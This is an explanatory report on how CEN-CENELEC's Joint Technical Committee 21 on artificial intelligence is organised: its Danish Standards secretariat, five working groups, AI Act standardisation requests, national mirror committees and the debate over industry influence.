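# How CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is organised: working groups, the Danish Standards secretariat and national mirror committees

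## What JTC 21 is and who runs it

CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 "Artificial Intelligence" (JTC 21) writes European standards for artificial intelligence, including those that support the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are private associations. CENELEC handles electrotechnical standards and CEN handles most other fields. They can set up a joint committee when a subject concerns both. Their members are the national standards bodies and national committees of 34 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Welcome to the world of European Standardization* (2026), a course for new committee officers. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, holds the secretariat of JTC 21, which means it runs the committee's office.

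CEN and CENELEC announced JTC 21 on 3 March 2021 in *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Seven weeks later, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which the committee's work now mostly supports. JTC 21 formally began on 1 June 2021.

JTC 21's scope extends beyond the AI Act. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité, reproduces the official scope statement. JTC 21 has to produce standards and other documents on AI and the related use of data, and to guide other committees that deal with AI. It also has to consider adopting international standards, such as those of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the worldwide committee on AI. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and was developing 35 more. Some of these, such as a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, cover subjects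 on which the Commission has not requested standards.

CEN-CENELEC says the committee has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries. In *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (2025), the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, counted about 200 experts from about 25 countries working directly in JTC 21, and more than 1,000 at national level.

### Why the AI Act depends on standards

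Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same. For example, the Act can class software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. It then requires the software to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but the developer also needs to know how to measure accuracy and what to document.

A harmonised standard is meant to supply that detail. It is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their sister organisation ETSI writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity only after this citation. This means authorities must presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's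 questions and answers on AI standards, the authorities then have the burden of proving that the product does not comply.

The Commission starts this process with a standardisation request, a legal act that asks for particular standards by a set date. CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse it. While the Commission is drafting the request, the CEN and CENELEC Technical Boards (the bodies above the committees) set up an ad hoc group to organise their side of the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) stresses that technical committees should give their views at that point. Work under an accepted request is called mandated work.

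JTC 21 has worked under two requests from the European Commission, which CEN and CENELEC file as M/593 and M/613. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), in which Danish Standards set out the dates for a working party of EU governments, shows that the Commission adopted the first request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The adoption came more than a year before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, and the deadline passed before any of the requested drafts had gone out for public comment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed the first request and replaced it with one based on the adopted law, with a new deadline of August 2026.

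The Commission wants standards on ten subjects:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logging
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

Portail Qualité listed one European standard written specifically for this request as published in July 2026: EN 18286, on quality management. Others, including those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, were still in development.

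Such delays matter because so much of the law waits on the standards. JTC 21 foresaw this early: in CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) it expected that applying the Act would "heavily depend" on them. In November 2025 the Commission went as far as proposing that the rules for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support tools were available, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which takes part in the committee.)

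### Who may decide what

Two Technical Boards oversee JTC 21, one for CEN and one for CENELEC, each with one permanent delegate per member. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the common rulebook for standards work, empowers the Boards to set up and disband committees, allocate their secretariats and appoint their chairs. The Boards also decide on the Commission's requests and rule on appeals. They create a joint committee together, by a weighted vote after consulting all members for 12 weeks, provided that at least five countries commit to taking part. They then fix its scope and approve its work programme. If the two Boards cannot agree on these matters, the question goes to a Presidential Committee.

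The Boards do not draft standards themselves, but they can change how a committee drafts them. In October 2025 they had JTC 21 set up a small group to finish six late drafts, as CEN-CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

JTC 21 makes decisions at plenary meetings, where each country has one common delegation, or by correspondence between meetings. Its 13th plenary, in Copenhagen in November 2025, drew around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. The committee proposes its own work programme, sets up working groups and appoints their convenors. After a draft has been through the Enquiry, the stage of public comment and a first national vote, the committee is responsible for how every comment is handled. It may delegate the sorting to a working group, but it must approve the outcome. The national members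 adopt European standards in a separate vote by correspondence, so the committee cannot adopt one at a meeting.

Since 4 February 2026, CEN's committees, rather than its Board, have decided whether to withdraw a document, remove a standard's link to EU legislation or ask for a second Formal Vote (the final vote) on a harmonised standard (CEN, 2026). For joint committees, this applies only where CEN is the lead association, the one whose procedures a joint draft follows. The lead depends by default on where the secretariat sits, but the committee can change it for a single project by simple majority.

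The five working groups write the text. Their experts serve in a personal capacity. The committee sets their task and timetable, and they refer problems back to it. A working group cannot open an Enquiry or adopt anything, but it has more influence than its formal powers suggest, because the later stages mostly consist of accepting, amending or rejecting wording that a working group has produced.

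CEN and CENELEC have a permanent staff in Brussels, the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre. It runs the office of the Technical Boards, and its director for standardisation is Secretary to both Boards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The Management Centre*. For JTC 21, it sends drafts to the national members, passes their votes and comments to the committee's secretariat, reports the result of the Formal Vote to the Boards and keeps the master copy of the finished standard. Its editors may correct obvious errors in an approved text, but only if the committee's Secretary agrees that they are errors.

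### What the secretariat does

Only a CEN or CENELEC member organisation can hold the secretariat of a joint committee. The Technical Boards allocate the secretariat under guidelines that also cover transferring it to another member. The member then appoints a Secretary to do the work. Kim Skov Hilding of Danish Standards signed JTC 21's 2022 business plan as Secretary and still held the post in September 2025.

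Before a meeting, the Secretary and the chair decide whether there is enough to discuss. CEN and CENELEC want committees to work by correspondence as far as possible and to meet only when the documents are far enough along to justify travelling. The Secretary then sends the calling notice, agenda and papers by fixed deadlines, and the national members register their delegates and name a head of delegation. Under CEN's job profile for the post, the Secretary must also make sure that the people needed for drafting, including convenors and experts, are available.

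During the meeting, the Secretary advises on the rules and writes the main decisions as resolutions that are clear enough to act on. The delegates confirm these resolutions before the meeting closes, and a report follows within four weeks. The Secretary also carries out the decisions, reports to the Technical Boards and reminds anyone who is late.

The chair, after consulting the Secretary, decides when a draft has the consensus needed to go to a vote. The Secretary then checks the draft against CEN and CENELEC's rules on structure and wording, sometimes with an editing committee, which may correct the language but not reopen technical arguments. The text must also be in the right electronic format and clear enough for the French and German standards bodies, AFNOR and DIN, to translate. Once the draft meets these requirements, the secretariat forwards it to the Management Centre for the Enquiry.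 The Secretary manages the comments that come back and records JTC 21's decision on each. If a Formal Vote is to follow, the secretariat also prepares the final text.

### The chair and the term of office

The secretariat nominates the chair, and the Technical Boards appoint them. A first term may last up to six years. The Boards may then extend it by up to three years at a time, and the rule sets no limit on the number of extensions. A chair appointed when JTC 21 began in June 2021 would need an extension by June 2027 at the latest.

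Hallensleben was still chair in July 2026, when he spoke for the committee at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Outside the committee, he was chief trust officer of the company Resaro in May 2025. Patrick Bezombes of France was vice-chair in May 2024, according to *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024).

The chair leads the meetings and must seek unanimity first, then consensus. The chair also judges whether consensus exists or whether someone sustains an objection. If doubt remains, the national members can settle the matter by majority, and the committee records the opposition.

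### Danish Standards' two roles

Neither the Secretary nor the chair has a vote, and both must "maintain strict impartiality" and set aside their national point of view. Danish Standards employs the Secretary, but it is also the Danish member. In that role it helps to form a Danish position, sends delegates and experts to argue for it, and votes like any other national body.

Danish Standards openly sees an advantage in holding such posts. It reports in *International secretariats* that in 2024 it ran 11 secretariats and, together with Danish experts, 30 working groups, "providing us with a platform to influence the requirements" on which members vote. This is in tension with the duty of impartiality, but it is not an admission of breaking it. The remark covers all its posts and does not mention JTC 21. A working group gives a Danish expert a far more direct way to shape a text than a secretariat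 does. The ban on taking a national view applies to the Secretary personally, so the member that provides the Secretary keeps its interests and any advantage it gains from early information and good contacts.

The Secretary's power is mostly over agenda and timing. The Secretary helps decide when the committee meets, what it discusses and when a draft is ready. The secretariat must check every draft before it goes to the Management Centre, so a slow check delays the draft by weeks. The Secretary, chair and vice-chair also keep the work programme up to date, and CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) calls the three of them the "JTC 21 management". Nominating the chair may be the office's largest power, because the chair later judges consensus.

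There are checks on most of this. Delegates confirm the resolutions, and the Boards can refuse a nominee and monitor progress against target dates. The secretariat has not been the main target of the committee's critics. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards, it objected to the influence of large companies and to secrecy about the experts' affiliations. None of its arguments, as the European Commission summarised them in its reply, concerned Danish Standards.

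Events in autumn 2025 suggest that the secretariat has limited control over timing. In September Danish Standards told EU governments that the secretariat, with CEN and CENELEC, had shortened administrative processing times and found more resources, and that it was monitoring the search for consensus unusually closely. It also asked national bodies to send better comments that reflected a real national consensus. Three weeks later the Technical Boards intervened anyway. Faster administration could do little about the causes that Danish Standards and the Commission identified. Danish Standards cited the complexity of the subject, the time that consensus takes and the many experts new to drafting standards. At the Copenhagen plenary, the Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

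## The five working groups and how they divide the drafting

When JTC 21 sets up a working group (WG), CEN's rules require the committee to state exactly what the group's work includes and excludes. If any of this is unclear, the convenor, who leads the group, must ask the committee to clarify it. The committee disbands the group once its work is done.

A working group can form subgroups for a stated purpose and a limited time, and only its own members may join them. The working group must keep each subgroup's papers and membership list in a folder open to all its members, so that a few experts cannot settle the wording without the others seeing it. CEN prefers new working groups to subgroups, but JTC 21 uses subgroups quite heavily. According to ETUC, WG 2 had three in 2024 for risk management alone.

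It is harder to find out who leads the groups than what they do. Hilding and Fischer's slides from May 2024 list the convenors but give none for WG 5, which was new at the time. The slides also show that Danish Standards held the secretariats of three working groups as well as the committee's, so its staff were closer to the drafting than its committee role alone would suggest.

StandICT.eu, a programme that funds European standards experts, has more recent convenor names for two groups. Its page *CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence WG1 Strategic Advisory Group* lists Patrick Bezombes as convenor of WG 1, and its profile *Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug* lists her as convenor of WG 5. The 2024 names for WG 3 and WG 4 may be out of date. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a StandICT.eu page about one of WG 4's drafts, lists Enrico Panai of France as a convenor without naming his group, so he may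 now lead WG 4.

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. "TR" marks a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements.

| Group | Task | Convenor | Main documents | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1, Strategic Advisory Group | Advice to the committee and issues that affect several groups | Patrick Bezombes (France) | TR 18347, overview of the standards | In development in July |
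| WG 2, Operational aspects | How organisations manage AI and show that it complies | Small Business Standards holds the post, probably through Emilia Tantar (Luxembourg) | EN 18286, quality management; prEN 18228, risk management; prEN 18285, conformity assessment | EN 18286 published; prEN 18228 ready for Enquiry in May; prEN 18285 in development in July |
| WG 3, Engineering aspects | Data, bias and methods of testing | James Davenport (UK) and Anders Kofod-Petersen (Denmark) in May 2024 | prEN 18283, bias; prEN 18284, datasets; prEN 18281, computer vision | In development in July |
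| WG 4, Foundational and societal aspects | Terminology, trustworthiness, ethics and environmental impact | Laurence Devillers (France) in May 2024 | prEN 18229, trustworthiness framework; EN 18274, AI ethicists | prEN 18229 in five parts, the first ready for Enquiry in May; EN 18274 published |
| WG 5, Cybersecurity | Security needs specific to AI | Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug (Germany) | prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Enquiry in Germany from May to July |

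### WG 1 and the issues that affect every group

WG 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, advises JTC 21 on how European standards can support trustworthy AI in the single market. It reports to JTC 21 and is drafting a document of its own. Confusingly, CEN and CENELEC also use "strategic advisory group" for a different kind of body. According to *CEN & CENELEC in Action*, those groups advise the Technical Boards on whether a topic needs European standards, last two years at most, and do not draft standards or similar documents.

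That document is TR 18347, a guide to the "architecture" of the standards. It explains to companies that provide high-risk AI systems what the main terms mean and how the harmonised standards relate to each other and to the AI Act. Following it will not give a company the presumption of conformity. DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* dates the start of the project to 17 October 2025. The main drafts had existed for at least a year by then, so the report could describe how they fit together but came too late to plan how they would do so.

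WG 1 also meant the report to help companies prepare while the standards were late. ETUC expected the report to reach Enquiry in early 2026, and the Commission had reviewed the final version by February. In July it was still in development, according to Portail Qualité, although the first of the standards it describes, EN 18286, was already out.

WG 1 hosts a subgroup called the Technical Coherence Forum, which looks for gaps, overlaps and contradictions between the groups' drafts. The forum has agreed to take up technical issues that concern more than one group, compare drafts to find terms that are missing or used inconsistently, and work through specific examples to see whether a requirement in one standard leads properly to the next. The examples are probably the most useful part for a company, because it has to apply several of the standards to the same product.

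JTC 21 created another subgroup, the Inclusiveness task group, in January 2023 after a joint proposal from ETUC and Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms. It began in WG 2 but moved to WG 1 because its subject concerns all the groups. According to the European Commission, someone from ETUC has chaired it from the start, and a representative of the consumer organisation ANEC recently became co-chair. SBS, some civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and the Commission are active in its monthly meetings.

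The task group's best-known product is a newsletter on the progress of each draft, which has about 500 subscribers. ETUC provides its secretariat and the task group reviews the contents. The drafts are confidential, so the newsletter is one of the few regular accounts outsiders can get of what the working groups are doing. The task group also surveyed JTC 21's members in 2025 and used the answers to propose ways to make participation easier.

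### Why WG 2 carries so much weight

WG 2 is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its standards cover how a company decides what its system needs, how it organises the work and how someone checks the result, whereas most requirements in the other groups' standards concern one property of a system, such as its accuracy or its logs.

iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*, a catalogue of the group's documents, describes the risk management process in the draft standard prEN 18228. The provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them and monitors whether the controls work. The process covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks to the company. The provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not fix the level, so two companies could follow the same process and accept different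 levels of risk.

Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the Commission's request requires WG 2's quality management standard, EN 18286, to align with the standards on the other nine subjects. A change in another group's draft may therefore mean more work for WG 2. Smith was the standard's project editor in 2024, when he also edited two WG 3 documents on logging and bias.

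WG 2 had to write this standard because the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and concluded that the two had fundamentally different objectives and ideas of "risk". CEN and CENELEC still put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as a European standard, but not as a harmonised one.

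In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that SBS held the convenorship of WG 2. SBS's *Digital Society* lists Emilia Tantar among its experts in the group in 2025, and Tantar (2023) says she became convenor in June 2021, so she probably still holds the post. A body for small firms therefore leads what is arguably JTC 21's most important group. This complicates the complaint that large companies dominate JTC 21 but does not refute it, because a convenor leads the discussion without deciding it, and the large companies' experts can still outnumber the others. In 2023 Tantar was also president of Luxembourg's national mirror committee on AI, so she was leading the drafting in WG 2 while chairing the committee that forms her country's position on JTC 21's work.

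WG 2's progress has been uneven. In late 2025 it worked through more than 400 requests to reconsider how comments on the risk management draft had been handled. The version that went to Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May. To finish sooner, the group had set aside material for a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up again in 2026. It also had to restart the editorial team for the conformity assessment draft. It hoped to send that draft to Enquiry by February 2026, but it was still developing it in July.

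### Engineering methods in WG 3, broader requirements in WG 4

WG 3 mostly writes about data and measurement. Its dataset draft, prEN 18284, covers how to collect and prepare data and how to measure whether the data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Its bias draft, prEN 18283, covers bias from the data and from design choices in the algorithm. In December 2025 ETUC reported that the dataset project needed more contributions. According to ETUC, experts spent three days on both drafts in Delft in January 2026, and WG 3 aimed to submit them to the Commission by 15 June.

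WG 3 shares much of its other work with SC 42, the international committee. This includes methods for evaluating language-processing software and testing the robustness of neural networks. WG 3 is developing its computer vision standards in Europe.

WG 4 has the widest range of subjects. It handles basic terminology, the competence of AI ethicists, environmental impact and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Its main project for the AI Act is the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229. In StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, the framework was still a single standard meant to cover five of the ten items in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

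WG 4 generally sets requirements for a system and WG 3 supplies ways to measure it, but both work on logging. WG 4's logging draft is CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). WG 3's is ISO/IEC 24970, developed jointly with SC 42 under international leadership. ETUC expected WG 3's draft to support at least part of Article 12 of the Act, on record keeping, if the Commission approves. A developer may therefore need to read both drafts.

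### WG 5 and its partners

WG 5, in full *Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems*, develops standards for the specific security needs of AI, according to DIN. It works with ETSI, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee on cybersecurity and data protection (Hallensleben, 2025). These partners matter because much of the expertise on security is outside JTC 21.

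The group's main project is prEN 18282. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that Germany published the draft on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July. In her StandICT.eu profile, Seyerlein-Klug says the main challenge is the mix of experts and knowledge in JTC 21 and WG 5, which makes the work "very difficult".

### Following Article 15 through the groups

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The Commission's request treats these as three separate subjects. JTC 21 has divided them between WG 4 and WG 5, and WG 3 supplies some of the methods.

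Take software that ranks job applicants by reading their CVs. WG 4's accuracy standard would cover how the developer establishes that the rankings are good enough, and WG 3's work on language processing could supply a way to measure this. WG 4's robustness standard would cover whether the rankings stay accurate when a CV has an unusual layout. If an applicant hides text in a CV to trick the software into ranking it higher, that is an attack and falls under WG 5's draft, prEN 18282. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists inputs designed to cause mistakes among the threats this draft covers, along with tampering with training data or pre-trained components.

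The hidden text is also a robustness problem, since the software has to cope with strange input whether or not anyone meant harm. WG 4 and WG 5 could define the problem differently, ask for different tests, or set conflicting requirements. A filter that removes suspicious text makes the software more secure, but it may also remove genuine qualifications and make the rankings less accurate. Unless the standards explain how to weigh security against accuracy, each developer has to decide alone.

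According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers security specifically for AI systems and "not conventional cybersecurity". If someone steals an administrator's password and edits the rankings directly, the developer needs other standards to deal with it. Article 15 isn't limited to AI-specific security, so a company could follow prEN 18282 completely and still have part of the legal requirement left to cover.

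Timing makes the drafts harder to compare. WG 4 split its single framework into two parts, with accuracy and robustness together in Part 2, and finished work on that part at the end of January 2026. By July, Part 2 covered transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows work on accuracy restarting as Part 4 on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness as Part 5. Germany's Enquiry on the cybersecurity draft had closed three weeks earlier. Some of the earlier text may well survive in the new parts, but people commenting on the cybersecurity draft could not check it against those parts.

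The changes have already made some references confusing. DIN's record for Part 2 has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency. In its robustness guide, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which is now the number of the transparency standard.

Much of the coordination depends on people who work in several groups. Seyerlein-Klug leads WG 5 and has also contributed to the drafts on quality management, risk management, accuracy and robustness, because she sees many dependencies between them. This overlap helps the groups coordinate, but it takes a lot of one expert's time and could easily be lost if that expert left.

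### The Commission's review of February 2025

The Commission found similar problems when it reviewed all the draft harmonised standards in February 2025. About a dozen officials took part, from its digital department and from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. They used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN-CENELEC for assessing finished standards. It asks, among other things, whether:

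- the requirements are consistent with EU law and do not reinterpret it
- the wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices
- the tests are reproducible and can show objectively that a product complies
- the requirements apply to the product, rather than to the company's competence or resources

The last criterion is an awkward fit for a quality management standard, which is largely about how a company works.

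The review found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. The Commission considered the exercise useful because it showed the experts what was missing and gave officials practice for the final assessment.

Several later changes address these findings, though the review may not have been the only reason for them. WG 4 split the trustworthiness framework into narrower standards. WG 2 revised the scope of the risk management draft to clarify which organisations it applies to. In WG 1, the Technical Coherence Forum and TR 18347 both deal with how the standards fit together.

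The Commission also became more involved. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft. In November 2025 the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before its Enquiry, so that a draft would not go through public comment and a vote only to fail at the end.

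The Commission had already assessed WG 5's working draft and listed the improvements it needed to qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team was rewriting it extensively and hoped to finish the new version before Christmas and resolve the comments on it by the end of January 2026. The draft reached Enquiry in May.

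## How people get in: mirror committees, experts and observers

Most people join JTC 21 through the national standards body of their own country. This takes three steps:

1. Apply to the national body, normally on behalf of an employer or another organisation, and pay any membership fee.
2. Join the national mirror committee, which follows JTC 21's work, comments on its drafts and forms the country's position.
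3. Ask the national body for an appointment to one or more of the five working groups.

Someone who only wants to influence the national position can stop after the second step. Experts in the working groups use CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which holds the drafts, minutes and member list. An expert from a non-profit organisation said it took nine months just to get access to documents, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation into who writes the AI standards.

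Some working groups want more people. Davenport said in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that WG 3 needed more input, especially on dataset governance, and advised people to ask their national body to nominate them. He also invited suggestions and papers by email, so researchers can send ideas to the group without joining it.

### Experts and delegates

An expert in a working group acts in a personal capacity and can argue for whatever they think is right, whereas a delegate at a plenary meeting presents the position the mirror committee has agreed. One person can do both jobs, so a Dutch engineer might argue in WG 3 for a strict test of bias, fail to convince the Dutch mirror committee, and then have to present the Dutch objection to that test at the plenary. Even the head of a delegation has no authority to depart from the national position.

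CEN and CENELEC normally allow each member at most three delegates at a plenary. The 22 countries at the Copenhagen meeting could have sent at most 66 delegates under that limit, but around 200 people registered. Unless the committee relaxed the limit a great deal, most of the people registered were experts, observers or guests.

Some countries have one member in CEN and a different one in CENELEC. In Germany, for example, the standards body DIN belongs to CEN, and DKE, which handles electrotechnical standards, belongs to CENELEC. In a joint committee such as JTC 21, the two members have to form one delegation and agree on one position, so a country with two members has no more say than a country with one.

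### How the mirror committees compare

Germany handles this with a single mirror committee for both organisations. DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence* identifies it as NA 043-01-42 GA, the DIN/DKE joint working committee on artificial intelligence. It mirrors JTC 21 and its working groups, so DIN and DKE can settle their differences before a plenary.

Danish Standards' *How does a committee work?* describes Danish committees in general. Danish Standards invites potential members to a kick-off meeting. At the first regular meeting, one member becomes chair and the committee decides who will take an active part in the international work. The committee typically meets two or three times a year. Members who go to international meetings report back to the others. A consultant from Danish Standards attends every committee meeting and prepares the members who will represent Denmark abroad.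 This support is separate from the neutral secretariat that Danish Standards provides for JTC 21.

When a draft reaches public consultation, anyone in Denmark can read and comment on it free of charge. The Danish committee goes through the comments, decides which to send on and recommends how Denmark should vote.

Only a few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three of them: AFNOR in France, NEN in the Netherlands and BSI in the UK, which is still part of the European standards system after Brexit.

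| Mirror committee | Members listed | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNOR (France) | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| NEN (Netherlands) | 52 | 30 members | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |
| BSI (UK) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 members |

Industry has a majority on all three mirror committees. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM are on both the French and the British committees. The make-up of a mirror committee matters more in one respect than that of any working group, because the mirror committee decides how its country votes.

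The lists probably make the committees look broader than they are. An officer active in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Those who follow the work are likely to be people whose employers pay them to do it.

The membership rules also favour companies with offices in several countries. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained that a company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch if it pays each membership fee. The fees are a minor cost for a multinational. A small firm with one office can normally join only one national committee.

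### Ways in without a national body

EU standards law gives small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers a right to be represented in standards work. Four European organisations, known as the Annex III organisations, represent them, and all four follow JTC 21. They can attend meetings, comment and send experts, but they cannot vote.

The European stakeholder organisations differ a lot in how active they are in JTC 21. SBS and ETUC lead groups, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all five working groups. According to the European Commission, ECOS, which represents environmental interests, seems to monitor the work without joining the technical discussions.

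The EU helps to pay for this. On average, it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while SBS has received €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. These sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. A Commission evaluation published in June 2025 found that EU money offsets most of the organisations' costs. Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can. Grants can cover most of a non-profit's costs and still leave it with fewer experts than a large company can send.

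The same evaluation found that the Annex III organisations think patchy participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe. ANEC is trying to fix this by in effect copying what the multinationals do, on a much smaller scale. ETUC reported that in February 2025 ANEC set up a task force to prepare nine consumer professionals from eight countries for their national mirror committees. They were also due to help ANEC's experts draft comments for use at national level.

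Other organisations can apply to become liaison bodies, which also take part without a vote. They include:

- 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online
- OWASP, which works on software security
- the Big Data Value Association
- NoLeFa, a pilot project for an EU facility to test AI products
- AIRISE, which promotes AI in manufacturing and has 14 member organisations from 11 countries

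JTC 21 also allows observers from outside Europe. Canada and Japan sent some to the plenary in Stavanger, Norway, in May 2025.

The Commission's seven observers are formally called "European Counsellors" and can neither draft nor vote. The two from outside the AI Office deal with cybersecurity and coordinating digital standards, and are less active. The officials still have considerable influence, because the Commission later decides whether to cite a standard. If one of them warns that a clause conflicts with the Act, the experts have a good reason to change it.

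### Does industry dominate?

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count JTC 21's members by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others clearly described as involved, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people: 54 from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. That leaves 29 in other categories. By its count, corporations and consultancies together made up 55%.

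The Inclusiveness task group's survey of its members gave a different result. According to the European Commission, it shows that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The survey, launched on 14 March 2025, asked members about their origin, gender, skills, time spent on the work and the interest they represented. One of the task group's aims, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), was to propose indicators to help working groups monitor how inclusive they are.

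These results conflict, since business and non-business participants cannot both be the majority. A change in membership is unlikely to explain the difference. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures. The survey began only nine weeks later.

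The treatment of consultants is a more likely explanation. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with corporations, arguing that nobody knows who their clients are. The survey had a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant could reasonably have chosen, but the Commission does not say how the survey defined "independent". In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, moving seven of the 24 consultants into that category would end the business majority.

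Both sources also have problems with coverage. The Commission counted more than 200 registered experts, so the LinkedIn search found about 70% of them at best, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm everyone's membership. Consultants may be overrepresented relative to civil servants because mentioning JTC 21 online can win them clients, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises their role. The Commission's account of the survey gives no response rate and no figure for any single group. Experts who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer.

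Companies and consultancies together therefore probably make up about half of the experts, though neither source can show whether they are a majority. The figures give much less support to the narrower claim that Big Tech dominates by numbers. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, which is about 10% of its list. More than half of the corporate representatives it found came from European companies.

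A stronger argument is that large companies have more influence than their numbers suggest. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that they all had the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that companies with an internal AI policy can offer it as a starting point for a draft and so influence how the draft is framed. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Much of this evidence comes from a few interviews, some of them anonymous, but Dornier also remembered experts from different countries defending the same company's comment.

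Companies have also hosted and sponsored plenaries. The February 2024 plenary took place in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the November plenary in Turin. The European Commission replied that national bodies take turns to host and choose the venue, and that the plenary after Dublin was at the University of Bath. This is a fair answer on Dublin, but hosting still gives a company goodwill and contacts, and a trade union would struggle to afford to host.

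Large companies were able to delay the quality management standard for the AI Act, but not to dictate its content. An expert who works in both JTC 21 and SC 42 told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as that standard. After an argument that delayed the work by more than a year, the experts agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and depart from it where European law required. Some interviewees suspected that such delays were deliberate, though they offered no proof.

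The Commission's main defence is that industry has to be heavily involved because the standards are highly technical and companies are their main users. That is a good reason to include companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret.

### What outsiders cannot see

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The European Commission says the members' own list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not their employer. Consultants do not have to declare publicly which client is paying them. An expert can therefore spend months negotiating with someone without knowing whose interests that person represents.

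Agendas and minutes are also closed to the public. Drafts are closed until the Enquiry because, under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the organisations taking part.

The code of conduct for experts is less strict than its critics suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as committing participants not to reveal others' identity or affiliation. The full sentence, which the European Commission reproduces, applies this to people who use information that is not in the official minutes, unless the other person consents. The rule protects people who speak frankly in a meeting and does not clearly prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of members. Some participants read it more broadly, and one told Corporate Europe Observatory that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

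JTC 21 publishes more than most standards committees. It has a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, and in autumn 2024 Hallensleben released a dashboard showing the progress of several dozen projects.
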